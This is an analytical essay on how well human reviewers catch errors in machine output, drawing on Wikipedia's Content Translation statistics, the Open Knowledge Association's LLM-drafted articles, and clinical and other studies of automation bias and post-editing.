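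Some of this may reflect weak human translations as well as strong machine translations. In 2023, one human translation from Chinese into English came 12th of 16, and judges found errors in 87% of its segments. The judges also counted minor faults of style, so this figure can't be compared with the rate of clinically impactful errors in Seattle, but it is further evidence that translation from scratch is far from error-free.

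The trend seems to have continued. The report on the next competition, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Kim and colleagues cite the report among their evidence that language models can match or exceed human translation on standard tests. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges in the 2026 competition ranked GPT-5.5 only eighth, though it is a much newer model than the one in the discharge-note trial.

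When raw machine translation is already more accurate than human translation from scratch, the reviewed version will be too, unless the reviewer makes it less accurate overall. The harder test in such cases is whether the reviewed version is more accurate than the raw one.

The 2026 competition is close to an ideal test because it included both human translation from scratch and human post-editing. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks all the entries, and post-editing appears decisively better. It came first or second in every language pair that included it, with an average rank of 1.3. Human translation from scratch ranked between 8th and 20th, with an average of 13.3.

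But the judge was a language model. FACET's developers suggest that it may be rewarding polished work, or that it may favour translations that closely follow the structure of the original, as post-edited ones tend to, and penalise the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. If the second explanation is right, the ranking reflects the model's bias and has little to do with errors.

Automatic judges may be unreliable when the translations are good. Kanojia and colleagues compared three widely used scoring programs with human judgments from the 2025 competition. Given two translations, the programs agreed with people about which was better in only 56% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same programs helped choose the best of many translations into Kazakh, a quarter of those chosen were in another language, nearly always Russian. FACET's judge works differently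 and may well be better, but only human judgments of the same entries could show that.

In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026), three professional translators ranked five Korean versions of 886 English segments, with 1 as the best rank. A human post-edited version averaged 2.58 and an ordinary human translation averaged 3.32. Both came from a public data set, WMT24++, in which the post-edits appear to be corrections of the human translations and not of a machine's. If so, the result shows that a second person's check considerably improved human translation, not that post-editing machine output is better than translating from scratch. The discharge-note trial seems not to have included manual translations checked by a second person.

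The uncorrected machine draft seems to have ranked last, with an average rank of 4.49. The versions corrected by GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, averaged 2.22 or 2.39, depending on whether the model saw the whole document. The translators therefore liked the machine-corrected draft at least as much as the human translation that a second person had apparently checked. These rankings cover only one language pair and don't show how many errors each version contained.

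Nobody appears to have published a count of errors before and after people edited the output of a current model. Minder and colleagues come closest, but they used three conventional translation systems, and the drafts they analysed had about 85 errors per 1,000 words.

Their counts allow a rough estimate of when editing would stop helping. The translators fixed 54% of the errors and introduced 26 new ones in about 4,200 words, or roughly 6 per 1,000. If those rates stayed the same with a better draft, the translators would introduce as many errors as they fixed when the draft had about 11 errors per 1,000 words. The researchers fixed more errors but also introduced more, and their break-even point is almost the same.

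The actual point is probably lower, because both groups made fewer changes when the draft was better and so had fewer chances to introduce errors. The estimate also treats all errors as equally serious.

Editors probably still have the most to add in languages with little training text. WMT (2026) included Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh in its latest competition. Kanojia and colleagues gathered up to 26 machine translations of each document from seven models, including two leading commercial ones, and report that for some documents in these three languages, no translation was trustworthy. An Armenian editor would still have plenty to correct in such a draft, while a Bengali or Spanish editor may now face a draft with very few errors and would need to find them without changing what is already correct.

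## What has happened where reviewed machine translation is published at scale?

Most of the experiments on post-editing used a few dozen short texts. Wikipedia's editors have published more than two million articles with the Content Translation tool, and most of these probably began as machine-translated drafts. Nobody appears to have counted the errors in a sample of these articles, so the evidence on their accuracy comes mainly from deletion records and disputes.

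### How Content Translation limits unedited text

Content Translation shows the original article beside the translation and carries over links and categories. For most pairs of languages it also supplies a machine draft. Before an editor publishes, the tool calculates how much of the machine's text the editor left unchanged. In 2019 it warned about any paragraph at least 80% unchanged and refused to publish an article at least 99% unchanged. These figures come from *Remove Machine Translation from Content Translation on Indonesian Wikipedia*, a thread on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers discuss their software.

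A later proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator has simpler default rules, which each language edition could adjust:

- The tool blocks an article with more than 95% unedited machine text.
- Between 85% and 95%, it warns the translator and tags the published article for others to review.
- For 30 days after an editor deletes one of a translator's articles, that translator's limit falls to 85%.

A translator who thinks a paragraph is already good can mark it as reviewed. A paragraph with 90% machine text then counts as having 85%.

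These percentages measure how much the translator changed, which is a poor guide to how many errors they fixed. Indonesian Wikipedia's editors asked the developers to remove machine translation from the tool, complaining that people altered just enough words to pass the limit and left wrong or unnatural sentences. The developers preferred a stricter limit and planned to block Indonesian articles with more than 40%, and later 70%, unedited text. A 40% limit forces a translator to rewrite most of the draft, however good it is.

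The opposite complaint came from a translator into Serbian in 2025, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Translator claims 100% of text of the article is not translated*. The translator considered a draft good enough, but the tool wouldn't publish it without superficial changes. Another Serbian speaker found mistakes in the draft, so it may have been right to stop it, but the limit would also have stopped a perfect one. A developer acknowledged that the tool doesn't measure how good a machine translation is, and that the restriction seems counterintuitive as machine translation improves. The restriction could even add errors if translators spoil correct sentences to meet it.

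In practice, the limits allow very light review. Velaga (2024), in *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles*, analysed about 500,000 translations from 2022 and 2023. In half of them, at least 82% of the text was unedited machine output, and in a quarter at least 92% was. Half took 13 minutes or less from start to last change. The linguists who corrected discharge notes needed about seven minutes for 75 words, and at that pace 13 minutes covers about 140 words. The median article in Velaga's data was about 4,000 bytes long, probably several hundred words in a language like Spanish.

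### Why editors delete fewer translations

Across all language editions combined, editors delete a much smaller share of these translations than of other new articles. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate cases where translation present an unusually high deletion ratios* gives the figures for 2019, and its *Measure the number of wikis were translations are deleted more often* (2021) gives those for 2020. Wikimedia's *Deletion statistics comparison* gives the quarterly figures up to mid-2024.

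| Period | Translations deleted | Other new articles deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5% | 11% |
| 2020 | 3% | 12% |
| July–September 2023 | 5.65% | 12.71% |
| October–December 2023 | 2.88% | 13.21% |
| January–March 2024 | 2.32% | 11.65% |
| April–June 2024 | 4.73% | 11.46% |

Uzbek Wikipedia probably accounts for most of the rise in the last quarter. Its editors deleted 2,036 of 15,340 translations, or 13%, but only 3% of other new articles. Fifteen other editions also deleted translations at a clearly higher rate that quarter.

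The Indonesian and Telugu Wikipedias were early exceptions. Indonesian editors deleted 27% of translations in late 2022, against 17% of other articles. Wikimedia Phabricator lists Kurdish and Occitan as repeated exceptions. Most of these editions are small, but German Wikipedia is one of the largest. Its editors deleted translations at a higher rate than other articles in at least five of the seven quarters from October 2022 to June 2024. In the last of these, they deleted 16% of translations and 13% of other articles.

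The overall gap in deletion rates is weak evidence that translations are more accurate, because editors delete articles for many reasons, including plagiarism and topics too minor for an encyclopedia. A translated topic has already survived in one edition, so it should be deleted less often for being too minor. An editor who finds a wrong date in an otherwise decent article will normally correct the date and keep the article. The quarterly figures also seem to include only articles created and deleted within the same quarter, so an error discovered a year later doesn't affect them.

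People who translate articles also differ from people who write other new ones. When a translation was its author's first edit, other editors deleted it 23% of the time, compared with 3% for everyone else's translations. First-time editors wrote about 2% of the translations in Velaga's data. If they write a larger share of other new articles, as seems likely, inexperience would explain some of the gap in deletion rates. English Wikipedia currently suspends the tool for newer editors, according to Wikipedia's content translation tool page. Wikimedia Phabricator's 2025 *Follow-up analysis of factors affecting deletion rate of translated articles* found that the number of articles a person had created predicted deletion better than any other factor, including experience with the translation tool. More experienced authors had fewer articles deleted.

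Editors almost never deleted translations that met Wikimedia's "standard quality" test. To pass, an article must meet five of six criteria, such as having at least seven sections, four references and an image. None of the criteria is about accuracy, so an article can pass even if the machine dropped a "not" or the references have nothing to do with the text.

Velaga found that translations that survived averaged 72% unedited machine text, while those that editors deleted averaged 61%. The pattern held for translators at every level of experience, and Velaga concluded that human changes might not necessarily improve a translation. But people also change more when the draft is bad, and a bad draft may end up as a bad article even after a lot of work. Separating these explanations would require giving similar drafts to different translators and counting the errors before and after editing.

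Deletion also depends on somebody looking. An Indonesian administrator described a prolific translator whose work nobody examined for a long time, until the administrator came across her poor article on Vichy France and then deleted some of her others. Until then, all of those articles had counted as successes in the statistics. A Wikimedia staff member agreed that deletion rates miss unchecked pages, and found that 60 of 116 recent Indonesian translations were still marked as unchecked. (The same message gives this as 36%, but 60 out of 116 is 52%.)

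### The Open Knowledge Association

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) is a Swiss non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, using language models for the drafts. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, describes the project in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026). In three years about 80 translators published 10,000 articles, roughly half of them in Spanish and Portuguese.

Each translator chooses an article, judges whether it is suitable, and uses the model to generate a draft. The translator then reviews the full draft, including its facts and citations, and publishes it. More experienced colleagues occasionally review samples, so most articles are reviewed only by the translator who generated them.

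In late 2025 OKA studied its own work on 119 articles in ten language pairs, with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss branch of the Wikimedia movement. It tracked what translators changed between the draft and the published article over 1,068 hours of work, and reports four results:

- Translators changed 27% of the machine's text.
- Of their corrections, 74% dealt with problems that the model had introduced.
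- The other 26% dealt with weaknesses in the original article.
- Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original.

Zimmermann reasonably concludes that nobody should publish such drafts without review. The corrections to the original articles are also a benefit, which comparing the translation with its source would not show.

The summary doesn't report how many errors remained in the published articles after review, or how many the same translators would have made without a machine. The 27% also doesn't show that the review was thorough. It is close to the 25% average for human-edited text in the surviving Content Translation articles, many of which took only minutes, though the two projects may have measured changes differently.

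The 5–6% figure may also make the drafts look safer than they were. It seems to come from the tracked corrections, and if so, it leaves out every meaning-changing error that the translator missed. When Robert's revisers read only the translation, they fixed accuracy errors about half as often as other errors. If OKA's translators had the same weakness, errors of meaning would have made up about 10% of all errors in the drafts and a larger share of the errors that reached readers.

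The translators in the study may also have worked more slowly than usual. If all the recorded hours went into the 119 articles, each took about nine hours. In a job advertisement that 404 Media quotes, OKA offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on length. That allows two to eight hours per article. Zimmermann says OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas.

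### What volunteers found

In early 2026, volunteers on English Wikipedia began checking OKA's translations. One of them, Ilyas Lebleu, found that a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a book page that did not mention them. Lebleu then checked the first few translations listed in the discussion. Some had swapped sources or new sentences with no source. In an article on the 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited material on unrelated subjects.

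Other volunteers complained that many of the translators had very poor English and either didn't read their work or couldn't see what was wrong with it. This complaint may date from October 2022, according to a machine-written summary of the dispute by the search company Kagi (2026). If so, it concerned the older translation software that OKA used at first. Whichever program wrote the draft, a translator who can't write good English is unlikely to recognise bad English in it.

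In the case Zimmermann considers the most serious, a translator added material that was not in the original, with a citation to an irrelevant page. He calls this a bad editorial decision rather than a mistranslation, though he accepts that the AI draft made it easier to miss. A second person comparing the translation with the original would have had a good chance of catching it.

Wikipedia's editors decided against banning the project. Under the new rule, they will block an OKA translator who has received four valid warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support, if anyone then finds another example. They may also delete that person's articles without examining each one, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for them. Future deletion figures for OKA may therefore depend more on who wrote the articles than on the errors in them.

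OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence whose claims they haven't checked against a cited source. It has also begun using a second model to compare each translation with the original, and is considering having translators review one another's work before publication. Zimmermann told 404 Media that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the hours worked. Similarly, in Velaga's data, people who had translations deleted by editors had created an average of 33 articles in the previous 24 hours, compared with 13 for the others.

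### Were fewer than 1% of the articles faulty?

Zimmermann's main defence is that volunteers flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for such problems, usually in a small part of the article. He adds that systematic problems would have led to mass deletions or suspensions, and neither happened.

But an article gets flagged only if somebody notices a fault and reports it. If 5% of the articles had a serious fault and volunteers flagged one in ten of those, they would flag 0.5% of all articles. If they flagged only one in 50 of the faulty articles, a 0.5% flag rate would mean that a quarter of all articles had a serious fault. Provided the flags are correct, the true rate can't be lower than the flag rate, but it can be many times higher. For the same reason, the absence of mass deletions is weak evidence.

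Volunteers are unlikely to find most of the faults, because finding them requires looking up sources and comparing texts in two languages. According to Kagi's summary, Wikipedia's editors discussed in 2024 sending OKA's articles through the volunteer queue that checks new drafts, and Zimmermann objected that several thousand articles a year would clog it. If the volunteers couldn't check that many articles before publication, they probably haven't checked most of them since.

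Lebleu's spot-check suggests that the true rate is above 1%. If only one article in a hundred were faulty, a person who checked ten at random would find two or more faulty ones about once in 230 tries. But Lebleu didn't say how many articles the check covered, the list may not have been a random selection, and some of the errors may have been minor. No one has measured how often volunteers' own articles cite the wrong source, either. An independent check of a few hundred randomly chosen articles, half of them OKA's, would be far more informative than the flag count.

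### Editions that few people can check

Editors deleted about 7.4% of 97,000 translations on the Wikipedias ranked 11th to 20th in size, and about 1.6% of 145,000 on those outside the top 50. There is no obvious reason why machine drafts should be better in smaller languages, and the results in Somali and Armenian suggest that they are often much worse. Velaga thinks the deletion rate is probably lower on small editions because they have too few active editors to keep up with new articles, and perhaps different expectations of quality.

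When someone does check the translations, they sometimes delete all of them. In the first quarter of 2023, editors deleted all 202 new translations on the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and all 36 on the Cree Wikipedia. On the Kashmiri Wikipedia, they deleted one of 46. The Kashmiri translations may have been far better, or perhaps nobody had read them closely.

In September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close the Wikipedia edition in Greenlandic, a language with about 60,000 speakers. According to the decision, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation software had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, citing a 2025 MIT report, reports that people who didn't speak Greenlandic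 had used such software to fill much of the edition. They couldn't read what they were publishing, so they couldn't have done even a monolingual review.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia had one qualified reviewer, an administrator with academic expertise in Greenlandic, who found and deleted machine-made articles. Wikimedia's language committee closed the edition anyway because there was no community to carry on that work. It said that any remaining content should move to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

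## How many machine errors do reviewers catch, and why do they miss the rest?

The catch rate for Wikipedia's translators is unknown because nobody knows how many errors their drafts contained. In a planted-error study, researchers avoid this problem by putting known errors into some machine drafts, mixing these with sound drafts, and asking people to review them all. They then count the planted errors that remain. If reviewers correctly fix 8 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%. The false-correction rate is the share of sound drafts that reviewers spoil.

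The design has its own weaknesses. Planted errors may be easier or harder to see than the ones a machine makes. People in an experiment may read more carefully than usual, or less carefully because no patient will suffer. Researchers also have to plant errors at a high rate, because if only one draft in a hundred were wrong, a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 drafts to come across 20 errors.

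### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use AI to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts of the answers. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained an error:

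- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the patient's symptoms might mean a blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one fixed all four. According to the clinical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, which put it at the bottom of that range.

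Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so for each draft, at least four must have edited the message without correcting the error. A hospital that logged edits as proof of review would have counted those messages as properly checked.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, reports that 90% of the physicians agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

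If the physicians added no errors of their own, their review cut the share of faulty messages from 22% to about 15%. But no physicians in the experiment answered the messages without a draft, so we can't tell whether the drafts caused the misses. A doctor who overlooks ketoacidosis when a draft mentions a stomach bug might also overlook it when writing from scratch. The sample is also small, and five catches out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere between about 9% and 49%.

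Some of these errors were omissions, which are especially hard for model judges to detect. Fox and colleagues, who compared their judges with published figures on human reviewers, note that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as plain factual errors. But *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for people to catch because they have to recognise what is absent. Four errors are too few to settle the question.

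### Experts checking an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted more errors and also measured false alarms. Twelve reviewers with teaching experience, all from Taiwanese universities, each watched 12 teaching videos and scored them from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They told reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

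The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the 26 false scores that the analysis used, and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They noticed undeserved praise somewhat more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%), but the size of the error made more difference than its direction. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four, the largest error possible on the five-point scale.

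The test was easy in some ways, because Dong and colleagues dropped any planted error that a reviewer couldn't verify from the video itself, along with cases where the experts had no clear consensus. Real errors may not meet either condition. In one of the biology videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged this error, but all 12 experts had accepted it when they scored the video alone, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge.

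The 44% measures only detection. Reviewers who noticed a false score seldom changed their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was false and 17% where it was about right. They had already scored the videos independently, so a reviewer who spotted a false AI score could rightly keep their own if it was sound. A post-editor has no independent version, so if she notices a doubtful dose in the Somali draft and doesn't correct it, the family gets the wrong dose.

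It is also unclear how often the false scores swayed people's ratings. Dong and colleagues put this "misdirection" at 17% of revised ratings on the planted items. If "revised" means only the ratings that people changed, that is about 11 cases out of 312. If it means all second-round ratings, it is about 53, which would be most of the changes.

### Radiologists and a pretend AI

The best-known figures come from an older experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a rating that the researchers had chosen but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

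*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect a catch rate. The middle column shows that radiologists given a correct suggestion still ended up with a wrong rating about one time in five. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, the formula for the residual error rate, using both columns, implies that the inexperienced readers would get about 38% of the images wrong, compared with 30% if they simply copied the supposed AI. The very experienced readers would get about 29% wrong, hardly better than copying.

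These figures describe how people respond to advice that they believe comes from a good AI. We can learn little from them about any real product, which would make different mistakes and probably fewer. The experiment also had no condition without suggestions, so part of the gap between the columns may be due to correct suggestions helping people, and some of the 12 images may have been harder.

### Transcriptionists with a recording

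Reviewers can catch far more errors than this. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 medical notes that doctors at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist who could listen to the recording corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers planted no errors. They made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version with it.

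| Version | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists cut total errors by 94%, from 8,161 to 461, and clinically significant errors by 91%. An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care. Both reductions account for new mistakes the transcriptionists made, such as typing "hom" for "him".

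The transcriptionists could check the draft against the recording. When the software changed a patient's age from 17 to 70, nothing in the sentence looked wrong, but anyone who played the recording could hear the right age. Biro's physicians had the patient's message but no record of the correct reply, so they had to work out from their own medical knowledge what the reply should say, and then notice that the draft differed. A bilingual reviewer of a discharge note, who can check the translation against the doctor's English, is closer to the transcriptionists' position.

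The recording is probably only part of the explanation. Correcting text was the transcriptionists' job, and they didn't have to fit it in between patients. The raw drafts averaged 38 errors each, so there was always another one to find, and many were plain nonsense, like "cereal" for "serial".

The doctors who signed the notes had dictated them and knew the patients, yet they removed only about 29% of the errors that the transcriptionists had left. They removed about half of the clinically significant ones. Comparing them with the transcriptionists is unfair, because the doctors saw only the errors that a professional had already missed. But some clearly hadn't read what they signed. Transcriptionists mark inaudible words with a blank and question marks for the doctor to fill in, and 16 of the 217 signed notes still had these marks. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

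In one case, a doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain, but the software left out "as needed". Neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored the phrase, and the sentence still read as a normal prescription without it.

The true error rates after review are probably somewhat higher than the table shows. The researchers used the transcriptionist's version as an aid when preparing their own transcript, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes. In a sample that two annotators checked, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found.

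### The catch rates together

Fox and colleagues cite several other figures. Clinicians in a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026) found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them, a figure Fox and colleagues regard as optimistic. Twelve radiologists in a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) found between 42% and 92% of missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone. On a set of medical notes called MEDEC, two physicians correctly judged whether a note contained an error 81% and 69% of the time. These last two figures aren't catch rates, because they also count correct notes that the physicians recognised as correct.

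| Task | Reviewers | Errors | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing AI replies to patients | 20 physicians | 4 planted | 25–35% | – |
| Checking AI scores for videos | 12 people with teaching experience | 26 planted | 44%, noticed only | 10% |
| Rating mammograms beside a suggestion | 27 radiologists | 12 planted | 20–46%, by experience | 18–20% |
| Finding omissions, with the source | Clinicians | – | 50%, noticed only | – |
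| Finding missing words in a text | 12 radiologists | – | 62% on average, noticed only | – |
| Post-editing translations into French | 4 translators | 358 by the machine | 54% | 26 new errors |
| Correcting speech recognition from a recording | Transcriptionists | 8,161 by the machine | 94%, net | Included in net figure |
| Signing the corrected notes | 144 doctors | 461 remaining | 29%, net | Included in net figure |

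Averaging these rates would be meaningless because the tasks, and even the definition of "caught", vary so much. But apart from the transcriptionists, most groups missed between four and eight errors in ten. An organisation that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch has little reason to assume they catch nine in ten.

### Do people defer to the machine?

A reviewer may miss a machine's error because they lacked the knowledge to spot it, didn't check, or trusted the machine over their own correct first judgment. Only the last two are automation bias. To distinguish them from a lack of knowledge, a researcher needs to know what the same reviewer would have decided without the machine.

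*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers checked 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in the artery wall, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that didn't exist. Inexperienced readers gave these scans the most reassuring rating 19 times out of 30 without AI, and 7 times when they saw the false marks. Moderately experienced readers gave it 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both cases.

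Reviewers can also miss errors because a machine didn't flag them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI failed to flag a cancer, the share of cancers that the median reader detected fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these images less, which is the most direct evidence that people check less when a machine reports nothing wrong. A post-editor using software that highlights suspect passages could similarly check the unhighlighted passages less.

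Experience helped against false marks on brain scans and helped somewhat with mammograms, but it isn't reliable protection. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) recount a result from an earlier generation of detection software in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best.

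A pathology experiment suggests that the effect can be fairly modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI program, which made natural errors. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test.

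In 560 assisted assessments, the experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of that threshold only 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%, and that the experts' estimates became more accurate overall with the AI.

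This 7% isn't comparable to the 80% of false suggestions that misled inexperienced radiologists, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Suppose that the AI was on the wrong side of the cutoff for six of the 20 images, and that every expert had judged those six correctly alone. The AI would then have had 168 chances to mislead someone, and the 38 cases behind the 7% would be 23% of those, still far below 80%.

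The AI may not have caused all of the 38. People's estimates vary between attempts, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so we don't know how often an expert would have crossed the line anyway.

### Anchoring on the draft

Even a reviewer who doesn't trust the machine may find its output hard to ignore. Psychologists call this anchoring. A number or suggestion seen early pulls later judgements towards it.

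Rosbach and colleagues measured how much an AI's estimate influenced experts. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each expert's final estimate from the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The earlier estimate got a weight of 0.55 and the AI's got 0.44. Leaving aside the model's constant term, an expert who had estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would move to about 29%. That is a compromise between the two estimates, but it crosses the 25% threshold.

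If two independent estimates are about equally good, going halfway usually beats sticking with either. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, though less far. A ten-second countdown raised the weight experts gave the AI's estimates from 0.41 to 0.48. The countdown didn't make experts abandon right answers more often, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19.

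Reviewers of a translation have no such middle ground. The text must say that a course of antibiotics lasts either seven days or five, and a reviewer who is half persuaded by the draft will generally leave it as it is. This could explain the translators' restraint in Minder and colleagues' experiment, but so could their training.

Wrong advice may mislead reviewers even when it doesn't come from a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Roy and colleagues describe, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. If that holds for text, errors in a colleague's translation would mislead a reviser much as errors in a machine's would.

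### Does fluent wording hide errors?

Language models write smoothly and confidently, which may make reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this idea plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. A direct test would give reviewers the same errors in polished and in clumsy prose.

Fluency can't be the main reason that doctors miss errors, although it does help to hide an error from someone who isn't comparing texts. Biro's physicians missed a misspelt medicine name about as often as they missed the other errors, even though a misspelling is visible on the page. The signed notes in Zhou and colleagues' study contained question marks, which are even more conspicuous. Fluency also makes no difference to a reader who has skipped the text.

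### Rare errors

Most of the drafts in Biro's experiment were sound, and the researchers suggest that this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", or a gradual loss of attention. They didn't test this, since every physician saw the same mix of sound and flawed drafts. Better evidence comes from searches of simulated baggage, where people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

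By that standard, all the planted-error studies gave reviewers favorable conditions. About 22% of the drafts in Biro's study were faulty, as were 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch's main set and 28% of the scores in Dong's, counting the planted errors that the analysis later excluded. A current system translating from English into Spanish may well get a far smaller share of sentences wrong. It also produces a much longer run of correct output than the ten mammograms that Dratsch and colleagues used to build the radiologists' trust.

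The notes that Zhou and colleagues studied show the same pattern in real work. The text transcriptionists reviewed had an error about every 14 words, and they removed nearly all of them. The text doctors then reviewed had one about every 240 words, and they removed fewer than a third. The doctors may have missed more partly because errors were rarer, but also because they lacked time and the remaining errors were harder to catch.

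The finished work can improve even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose a machine improves from 22% faulty draft messages to 2%, and the reviewers' catch rate drops from a third to a tenth. The share of faulty messages after review still falls, from about 15% to 1.8%, but reviewers now catch only one faulty message in every 500 they check.

### The effort of correcting

Accepting a draft takes one click, while rejecting it often means writing something better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference in effort changes what people accept. They recruited 2,784 American adults online to each check ten carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants, chosen at random, only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct any figure they flagged.

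The people who had to supply corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong figures. Because participants were assigned to versions at random, the extra work is very likely the cause. This makes detection studies a less reliable guide to post-editing, which always includes that work. A linguist who only has to flag doubtful Somali sentences might flag more of them than one who must rewrite each sentence she questions.

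Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect. This fits poorly with Lijo's model, in which a worker weighs the effort of checking against the consequences of an error, because a reward for accuracy should make that worker check more. Perhaps the bonus was too small to matter, or perhaps people take the easier option without weighing the two.

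The best predictor of performance was the participants' opinion of AI, which they had given in a separate survey at least a week earlier. Sceptics detected more of the errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. Nobody can assign opinions at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as being more careful generally. The task also contained many errors, and the same suspicion might do more harm than good on a nearly perfect draft.

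## In other fields, does reviewed machine work beat manual work or the machine alone?

Reviewers who miss half of a machine's errors can still produce better work than people without the machine, provided the machine's draft was good. In the courts, medical research and cancer screening, reviewed work has generally matched or beaten manual work. Far fewer researchers have also tested the machine alone, and those who did often found it more accurate without the person.

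### Debt cases in Los Angeles

When a company sues someone over a debt and the person never answers, the company can ask for a default judgment, which may let it take money from the person's wages. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. In the rest, nobody argues the other side, so the court's staff have to check the company's papers against more than a dozen legal requirements, with about four minutes per case.

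*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) first tested how well this manual check works by re-examining 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to firms that buy unpaid debts. In 4% of cases, a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, the firm should have corrected its papers first.

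The same team built an assistant on the model GPT-4.1. It searches the case file, which averages 55 pages, recommends a pass or fail on each requirement, and quotes the passages behind each recommendation. Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues randomly chose who got the assistant. All the students had the full file and decided for themselves whether each requirement was met. Those with the assistant also saw its recommendations and could click through to the quoted page.

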